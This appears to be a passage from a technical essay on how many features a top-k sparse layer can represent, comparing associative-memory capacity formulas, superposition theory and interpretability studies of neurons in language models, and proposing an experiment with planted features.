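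Features that rarely occur together can share units with little interference, while features that often occur together may need separate units. But Shi and colleagues also describe models in which such features overlap in a way that helps to reconstruct both. The classical formulas average over random overlaps, so they don't predict which features will share units.

A trained layer is unlikely to reuse its units uniformly because its features differ in importance. It can reduce its loss by giving common features dedicated units and having rare features share units, or by dropping rare features altogether. Giving some patterns better codes has no such benefit in a memory that must recall every pattern equally well.

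### Computing with overlapping codes

Adler and Shavit ask how many features a network can compute, not just store, when both its inputs and its outputs have overlapping codes. They give each feature a random code of about log F units. The network reads a feature by averaging the activity of the units in its code and checking whether the average exceeds one half.

Their simplest task is to permute the features, so that feature 1 in the input might become feature 7 in the output. The connection matrix is a sum of one term per feature, each linking the units of the feature's input code to the units of its output code. A hetero-associative memory stores pairs of patterns in the same way. The stored patterns correspond to feature codes, not to the activity patterns of the whole layer. With codes of w units, the interference at each output unit is of order Fw²/n². Deriving the load of a lightly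 filled Willshaw net with F pairs of w-unit patterns gives the same expression, which explains why both systems reach a capacity of n²/(log n)² when the codes have about log n units. At that capacity, each unit belongs to about n/log n feature codes.

To compute "red and square", the network gives red and square the same code in an intermediate layer. Each unit in that code receives an input of 2 if both features are present and 1 if only one is. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU leaves the units active only when both are present. This computation depends on the overlap between codes, whereas in an associative memory overlap only causes errors.

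This method works when each input feature contributes to few outputs. If a feature contributes to more than about F^(1/4) of the F outputs (about 32 when F is a million), Adler and Shavit give it one reusable code instead of a separate code for every output. Their full construction computes F arbitrary pairwise ANDs with on the order of √F log F neurons in each layer, so n neurons per layer can compute on the order of n²/(log n)² ANDs.

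They also prove an upper limit on the number of features, F, by counting the bits in the weights. F features can be permuted in F! ways, so specifying one permutation takes about F log₂ F bits. A fixed number of n × n weight matrices with a constant number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits, so F can be at most on the order of n²/log n. The Willshaw net reaches only n²/(log n)² because it stores random patterns of about log n active units, each of which takes about (log n)² bits to specify.

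The construction is exact for inputs with at most two features present. For s features, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about s2ˢ log F, and s2ˢ alone is over a million at s = 16. The upper limit applies to a network design that must be able to compute any permutation or any list of ANDs, given the right weights. Shi and colleagues stress that a particular function may need far fewer neurons.

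Hänni and colleagues study one such function, which computes the ANDs of all pairs of features. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and is active if at least two of them are present. To read the AND of two features, we average the activations of the neurons connected to both. If the input features already have overlapping codes, about √F neurons are enough for F features, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required accuracy. So n neurons can compute about n⁴ ANDs from about n² input features. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, because the network always computes all the pairwise ANDs rather than an arbitrary list of them.

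Errors would accumulate across many such layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the interference before it spreads. A network of width n can then emulate Boolean circuits of width about n^1.5. In an appendix, they estimate informally that a layer can store and compute with about n² features.

The table compares the orders of growth, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1.

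| Task | Order of growth | Formula at n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing random sparse patterns in a Willshaw net | n²/(log n)² | 1.4 million |
| Arbitrary ANDs or permutations, Adler and Shavit's construction | n²/(log n)² | 1.4 million |
| The same tasks, Adler and Shavit's upper limit | n²/log n | 19 million |
| Width of a deep Boolean circuit, Hänni and colleagues | n^1.5 | 2.1 million |

These numbers aren't estimates of capacity. Although n^1.5 grows more slowly than n²/(log n)², it is still larger at n = 16,384, and n²/(log n)² overtakes it only above 65,536 units. The results of Hänni and colleagues also hide logarithmic factors, which Shi and colleagues show can be enormous. One of their widths includes a factor of (log F)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

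More precise constants are available for a different kind of code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, add up random Gaussian directions for the s features present and read the AND of every pair. Each pair has a readout that is close to 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two features are present, and a threshold between 1 and 2 decides whether both are. If ln s is small compared with ln F, the required number of units is:

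| Threshold | Expected number of wrong ANDs tends to zero | All ANDs correct with a probability tending to one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.5 | 16 s ln F | 8 s ln F |
| Chosen optimally | 4 s ln F | 2 s ln F |

The two error criteria differ because errors tend to occur together on the same input. If the reading of an absent feature is very high, the network may report it together with many of the features present. Inputs that cause this can be very rare and still raise the average number of errors.

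With 64 of a million features present, the full formulas give a required width of 12,400 to 18,400 units, so a layer of 16,384 units would be close. But a top-k layer with k = 64 would discard 99.6% of the values in such a code.

### A layer with 16,384 units and 64 active

With n = 16,384 and k = 64, the layer has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible activity patterns. If each feature has its own unit, the layer can represent 16,384 features, with 64 active at once. The table lists the alternatives.

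| Units per feature (w) | Features shown at once | Features that fit without sharing | Average reuse, F = 1,000 | Average reuse, F = 16,384 | Average reuse, F = 50,000 | Average reuse, F = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16,384 | 0.06 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 32 | 8,192 | 0.12 | 2 | 6 | 122 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 0.24 | 4 | 12 | 244 |
| 8 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.49 | 8 | 24 | 488 |
| 16 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.98 | 16 | 49 | 977 |

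The dashes mark cases where some features would share a one-unit code. For the same n and k, average reuse can range from 0.06 to almost 1,000. With 1,000 features, even 16-unit codes can avoid overlapping.

Random four-unit codes seem attractive for a million features because false detections are rare and 16 features still fit at once, but they may cause more trouble in the next layer. Suppose that layer must map each four-unit code to a new four-unit code through on/off connections, as a Willshaw net does. The capacities below are derived from the random-code formulas, treating connections as independent.

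If only one feature is present, a wrong output unit turns on when it has connections from all four active inputs. The connections can serve about 1.55 million features before the average number of wrong units turned on reaches one, and each unit belongs to about 380 codes. If 16 features are present, 64 inputs are active, and connections from any four of them are enough to turn on a wrong unit. The capacity falls to roughly 50,000 features, and each unit belongs to about 12 codes on average.

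Dedicated units support 16,384 features, 64 at a time, without interference in this task. Four-unit codes would allow about three times as many features but only a quarter as many at once. Learned graded weights might improve on this, but the pattern capacity for single cues exaggerates the benefit of sharing units.

The better choice also depends on how often each feature occurs. Suppose there are 50,000 features and each input contains 25 of them. We can compare equally common features with features whose frequency is inversely proportional to their rank, so that the tenth most common occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. The derived figures give the number of features the layer can show if it always keeps complete codes.

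| Code | Shown if all features are equally common | Shown if frequency falls with rank |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each of the 16,384 most common features | 8 | 22 |
| Four-unit codes for all 50,000 features | 16 | 16 |
| One unit for each of the 8,192 most common, four-unit codes in the other 8,192 units for the rest | 19 | 25 |

Sharing units between features is better than dedicating a unit to each feature if all features are equally common, but worse if their frequencies are very unequal. A mixture of shared and dedicated units does best in both cases. Average reuse in the mixed code is about 11, even though half of all units each represent only one feature.

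Computing new features also takes up places. In the all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues, suppose each input feature connects to 256 of the 16,384 neurons. Two features then share four neurons on average, although about 2% of pairs share none. With six features present, the 15 pairs activate nearly 60 neurons, close to the limit of k = 64. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features present, so computing all the ANDs uses up places much faster than representing the features would.

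### What reuse would look like in measurements

To measure reuse, we need a list of features, a way to tell when each is present, and a rule for deciding which units belong to each feature's code. Units in a trained layer have graded values, so the number of codes a unit belongs to depends on the cutoff we choose. If we use a second sparse network to find the features, the number it finds also depends on that network's size.

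The table compares two codes for the 16,384-unit layer. One gives each of 16,384 features its own unit, and the other gives each of 50,000 features a random set of four units. All of the table's entries are derived. The last two rows assume that the features present are equally strong and share no units, and that chance decides which units remain active.

| Measurement | Dedicated units | Random four-unit codes |
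|---|---|---|
| Feature codes per unit | 1 | 12 on average, usually between 5 and 19 |
| Other features that share a unit with a given one | 0 | About 49 |
| Effect of switching off one unit | One feature disappears | About 12 features lose a quarter of their codes |
| Complete codes when 20 features are present | 20 | 8 |
| Complete codes when 80 features are present | 64 | Almost none |

The last two rows suggest an experiment in which we present inputs with more and more features and record the errors. With dedicated units, the layer can represent up to 64 features without loss, and each additional feature displaces one other. With four-unit codes, 20 features need 80 units but only 64 can be active, so each feature has only a 40% probability of keeping all four of its units. Errors should therefore rise steeply soon after the 16th feature.

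Membership counts alone can't distinguish overlapping codes from rotated codes whose feature directions stay at right angles. Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure that can. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, its dimensionality is

Dᵢ = |vᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. The value is 1 if no other feature direction overlaps with vᵢ, and it falls as overlap increases. Rotation doesn't change it. For random w-unit codes, the average is close to 1/(1 + F/n) by derivation, or 0.25 for the 50,000 features in the table. This doesn't depend on w, so a complete description needs both the dimensionality and the number of memberships per unit.

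Features may also overlap for reasons other than lack of space. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, between unrelated features that rarely occur together, from structural interference, between features whose relationship the geometry represents. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and the days of the week because they are related. The capacity argument predicts the incidental kind, so we should check whether overlapping features are related and how often they occur together, as well as counting overlaps.

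Widening the layer is a more direct test. If features share units because there are too few, reuse should fall as n increases while the features and training data stay the same, and disappear once every feature can have its own unit. Any reuse that persists beyond that point must have another cause. Shi and colleagues describe an example from work by Lecomte and colleagues, in which some features shared a neuron even though there were enough neurons for all of them. Random starting weights had put these features on the same neuron, and regularization or noise kept them there.

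## What trained networks show about unit reuse

We can learn little about unit reuse from a top-k network's accuracy, because a layer of dedicated units and a layer of shared ones can perform equally well. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that Makhzani and Frey introduced the top-k rule in their k-sparse autoencoders to replace a penalty on activity that also weakened useful activations. We can tell from the autoencoders' classification scores that the rule works, but not how many features each unit represents. For that, we need to know which inputs activate a unit and what changes when we alter the unit.

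### Language models with top-k layers

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They used it in every layer except the last two and kept k = 64 of n = 1,024 or 2,048 units active. The models had up to 24 layers and learned to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from about 20 billion tokens of web text.

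With 64 of 1,024 units active, the average unit is on for one token in 16, or 1.25 billion times in 20 billion tokens. Reuse, measured as the number of patterns a unit belongs to, is therefore very large by arithmetic alone, and would be just as large if every unit had a single meaning.

To study meaning, Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If p_d is the share of a unit's total activation that falls on token d, its token entropy is

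−Σ p_d log p_d.

This measure is zero for a unit that responds to only one token and largest for a unit that responds equally to all 32,000 tokens. In the 24-layer models, units averaged between 6 and 7 in every top-k layer. Units in an ordinary model averaged 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers and 8 to 9 near the output.

An entropy of 6 to 7 is lower but still indicates a broad response. A unit that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens would have this entropy if it is measured with natural logarithms, or between 64 and 128 tokens if it is measured with base-2 logarithms. These tokens could all be instances of one feature, such as numbers, or of several unrelated ones.

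Top-k also lowers the entropy simply by removing weak activations. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 1 for each of 100 tokens and 0.01 for each of the other 31,900. Its entropy is about 9.5, using natural logarithms, because the weak activations together outweigh the strong ones. Setting the weak activations to zero reduces the entropy to 4.6, although the strong responses haven't changed.

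A second measure, semantic entropy, takes the tokens that activate a unit most strongly, compares the embeddings of every pair (the vectors the model uses to represent the tokens), and calculates how widely the similarities vary. The averages were 3.0 to 3.7 for top-k units and 4.3 to 4.4 for ordinary ones. But a low value only means that the similarities cluster around a few values, which need not be high. A unit that responds to two tight but unrelated groups of equally frequent tokens could score just 1 bit, and so look more specialized than the average top-k unit, because half the pairs would be very similar and the other half equally dissimilar.

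Both entropies were lower with 2,048 units than with 1,024. We would expect this if extra units reduced sharing, but since k stayed at 64, the average unit was active half as often, which could also have lowered the entropies.

The interventions are better evidence. Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand and added a constant to one unit's activation at every position. Amplifying a "number" unit after the words "Once upon a time" produced a stream of words such as "seventeen", "five" and "fourteen". Another unit, labelled "work", responded selectively to that word in nearly all layers by the end of training. So some units in a top-k network have a readable role that affects the output. But these units were among the most specialized, so we can't infer from them what a typical unit does. Amplifying a unit also doesn't show whether it belongs to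 the codes of other features.

The top-k models may have dropped some features instead of separating them. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the larger 24-layer model fell from 64% to 33%, only slightly better than guessing among four answers. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy as largely on par with the ordinary models.

### Why competition doesn't guarantee one meaning per unit

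Units can also compete without a fixed k. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each unit's input by its softmax, the exponential of that input divided by the sum of all the exponentials:

x · softmax(x).

If two units receive inputs of 3 and 1, SoLU makes the first 22 times as active as the second instead of three times. The aim was to make units monosemantic by reducing the number that are strongly active together. In later work on SoLU models, automatically generated descriptions fitted units well in early layers but less well in later ones.

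Competition between units may not be enough to prevent polysemantic units. Suppose one of eight equally likely features is present at a time, and the network must predict a different token for each. Its hidden layer has two units, and at most one can be on. If each unit represents one feature, the other six features leave both units off, and the network needs another 1.94 bits on average to identify the right token. If three features activate the first unit, three activate the second and two leave both off, it needs only 1.44 more bits. Training to predict tokens would therefore favor polysemantic units, even though the two units are never active together.

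The next layer can't determine which of the three features turned a unit on, so this isn't superposition in the sense of a recoverable code. But its estimate is still better than it would be with dedicated units.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models whose connections were limited much more severely than their activity. The models had widths in the thousands and learned to predict the next token of Python code. They kept about one activation in four (k ≈ n/4), but in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The running example of 10 active units in 1,024 keeps about one unit in 100 active and does not limit connections.

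They examined 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still reaching a target loss, fixing the activation of each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

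The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons in an early layer. One responds to both kinds of quotation mark, while the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 may serve other purposes.

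Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts they found kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution, and only some did so exactly. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of units may be useful, or that much wider models might avoid it.

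The classical memories help explain why limiting connections should reduce reuse. In the running example, a Willshaw output unit with 1,024 incoming connections belongs to about 71 patterns. If it had only ten connections, the number each pattern uses, it could belong to at most one. The weight-sparse models combine this restriction with a mild limit on activity, so they don't isolate the effect of top-k. Gao and colleagues also found that with sparse weights, more units could be active before features became polysemantic, so reuse doesn't depend on k/n alone.

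*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of units in the same type of network. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are individually interpretable, far more than in an ordinary network used for comparison. But a connection can have a clear role even when the units at its ends have several. In the Willshaw net at half load, for example, about two-thirds of the active connections serve only one pattern, while each unit serves dozens.

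### The toy model behind the capacity account

The idea that networks share dimensions because they lack space comes largely from a toy model by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses F features into a smaller hidden layer and is trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were present and how heavily the loss weighted errors in each. According to Shi and colleagues, training gave some features their own dimensions, made others share dimensions and dropped the rest.

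The five-feature pentagon shows why the result depends on sparsity. Suppose the features are on or off and their directions have length 1. Neighboring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1, its neighbors' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbors' readings. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but making every direction 20% longer and adjusting the bias brings it back to 1. The model then makes no error when only one feature is present.

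When two features that aren't neighbors are both present, their readings fall to zero and the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.45. Such errors are fairly rare when each feature is present 10% of the time, because two or more then occur together in only 8% of inputs. When each is present half the time, this happens in 81% of inputs, and it is better to represent only two features accurately.

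Besides pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Each feature's dimensionality, which is higher when its direction overlaps less with others, was 1/2 in a pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. They presented this classification as tentative, and later work shows that it depends on the model. With a quadratic loss and without the shapes that ReLU makes useful, many features may share one large block instead. When features are correlated, their directions can form clusters or circles.

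In a comment accompanying the original report, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without a bias and found a "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often present, they can share the same direction with equal weights, even though they are independent. The hidden value then indicates roughly how much of the two is present in total, but not which one. Sharing can therefore lower the loss even when features aren't sparse.

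The toy model can't predict whether individual units will be polysemantic, because its output depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same if we rotate the hidden layer. A code with one feature per unit has the same loss as a rotated version in which every unit responds to several features. The model can still predict how many features share a space and how much their directions overlap. But top-k treats each unit separately, so rotation usually changes which values are kept, and applying the toy model's results to top-k layers would require a new analysis or experiment.

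### Sharing when there are enough units

Lecomte and colleagues traced some unit sharing to random starting weights, and lack of space can't explain that sharing. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte's group established the role of the starting weights in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

We can estimate how common such sharing might be by assigning each feature to a unit at random. With 1,024 features and 1,024 units, 63% of the features would share their unit with at least one other, and 37% of the units would have no feature. With ten times as many units, 9.5% of the features would still share. These figures are only a reference point, because training can separate features that start on the same unit.

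Even so, they suggest that sharing left over from the starting weights should decline gradually as the layer widens, rather than stop once every feature can have its own unit.

### Neurons in ordinary language models

The studies published in autumn 2026 examined neurons, the hidden units in the multilayer perceptrons of ordinary language models. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition in trained networks. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

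A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative counts as two clean poles. If the 90% applied independently to both poles, about 81% of neurons would detect mainly one thing at each pole. Units in a top-k layer that discards negative values have only one pole, so this way of counting would suit such a layer well.

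Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how we treat weak activations and what we count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Many mixtures that look arbitrary develop step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

Cammarata also retrained an image network, InceptionV1, with more modern components, at sizes differing by up to a factor of 300. In the small versions, one neuron represented many kinds of car, whereas larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The small versions didn't put unrelated things on the same neuron. The capacity argument usually treats the number of features, F, as fixed, but a network with too few units can also represent fewer, broader features. The broad car neuron looks heavily reused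 if we count every kind of car as a feature, but not if we count "car" as one feature.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router selects a few groups of neurons for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the selected groups and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This amounts to adding a top-k rule with n = 4,096 and k = 320 after training, and the result suggests that the weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions.

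Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. They grouped these circuits into modes, or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but some were polysemantic. Short descriptions of each neuron were 95% accurate at distinguishing text that made it fire from random text, but a description can pass this test and still miss a rare second role.

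In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number across all layers rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Either many features are present at once in these models, or each feature uses many neurons, so a small k would be a severe restriction.

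inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. These results concern sparsity, not the 90% estimate, which the reply leaves for a later labelling study.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running sum that connects the layers. They translated these vectors into readable concepts and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

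In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. This neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by the subjects that activate it, but it contributes the same name in both cases.

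The 1% figure applies to individual occasions, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron contributes across all inputs. A later layer might also use the same vector differently in different contexts. But if a unit belonged to a dozen random feature codes and its output carried part of each, it would normally add several unrelated concepts whenever it was active. The finding is therefore evidence against that kind of reuse in the sampled cases.

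Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron illustrates the difference between pattern reuse and feature reuse, since it helps recall several facts but always supplies the same name.

None of these models was trained with a top-k layer, so their neurons didn't have to compete to be among k active units. That competition could increase or decrease reuse. Codes that use several units per feature would fill the k slots faster, which favors dedicated units, but a network with fewer active units might also encode more information in each.

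If the 90% estimate is right and most units have only one feature, the layer is very different from a random code, but its average reuse could still be high. Take the earlier example with 50,000 features in a layer of 16,384 units. If each feature had a random four-unit code, the average unit would belong to 12 codes, and we would expect only about one unit in the layer to belong to fewer than two. If instead 90% of the units had one feature each, they would represent about 14,700 features. If the other 35,300 features had four-unit codes in the remaining tenth of the layer, each unit there would belong to about 86 codes on average.

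### An experiment with planted features

These trained networks are difficult to compare with the capacity formulas because natural text and images don't come with a list of features. An experiment could solve this by using artificial inputs whose features are known. Each input would be a list of F zeros and ones, with a one for each of the s features present. The network would pass it through a top-k layer of n units and learn to reproduce the list. We could then vary F, s, n and k separately.

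Each feature in the experiment should have its own input. If features already overlap before they reach the top-k layer, we might blame the layer for a loss that occurred earlier. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are reduced to two input values. The second and third features point in opposite directions, so the input contains only their difference, 0.2. A sparse autoencoder with weights that are optimal for reconstructing the input returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reproduces both input values exactly but gets the second and third features wrong.

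To measure reuse after training, we could switch off one unit at a time and record which features the network then reproduces worse by at least some fixed amount. A feature's code would then be the set of units whose removal harms its reproduction. Defining the code by activity alone would be misleading, because a top-k layer may keep ten units on when only one of them matters.

If training fills all k places with the codes of the s features present, each code has k/s units and the average reuse is

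Fk/(sn).

For n = 1,024 and k = 10, this gives:

| Features (F) | Present at once (s) | Must features share units? | Average reuse if all ten places are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | No | 5 |
| 512 | 10 | No | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | No | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | Yes | 98 |
| 10,000 | 2 | Yes | 49 |
| 10,000 | 5 | Yes | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Yes, or drop some | 10 |

The first row tests whether training uses extra places simply because they are available. A reuse of about 5 would mean it does, while 0.5 would mean each feature has its own unit. In the last row, each feature has room for only one unit, so a unit shared by ten features can't show which of them is present. The network could instead represent 1,024 features properly and ignore almost 9,000. We therefore need to record both how many features the network reproduces correctly and how many codes each unit belongs to.

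A control network could keep its random input weights fixed and train only the output. Each feature presented alone would activate ten essentially random units, much as an address does in Kanerva's memory. With 10,000 features, each unit would be active for about 98 of them. Comparing this network with the fully trained one would show how much learning changes reuse.

We could test what causes any sharing by keeping F at 1,024, increasing n from 1,024 to 10,240, and repeating each run with different starting weights. If the starting weights cause the sharing, some should remain even in the widest layer, and different pairs of features should share units in each run.

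We could train the layer on 7,270 features that occur one at a time and record its activity pattern for each. A separate Willshaw net would then store each pattern as a cue paired with a random ten-unit pattern. If the learned patterns each have ten active units and otherwise behave like random ones, the Willshaw formula predicts about one spurious unit per recall. More errors would suggest that the learned patterns overlap more than random ones or use some units too often. We could then repeat the test with features that differ in frequency or tend to occur together.

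It would also be worth changing the loss, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results depended on it. Another useful change would be training the network to output ANDs of features instead of the features themselves. This would test whether codes that are good enough to reproduce an input are also good enough for the next layer to compute with.
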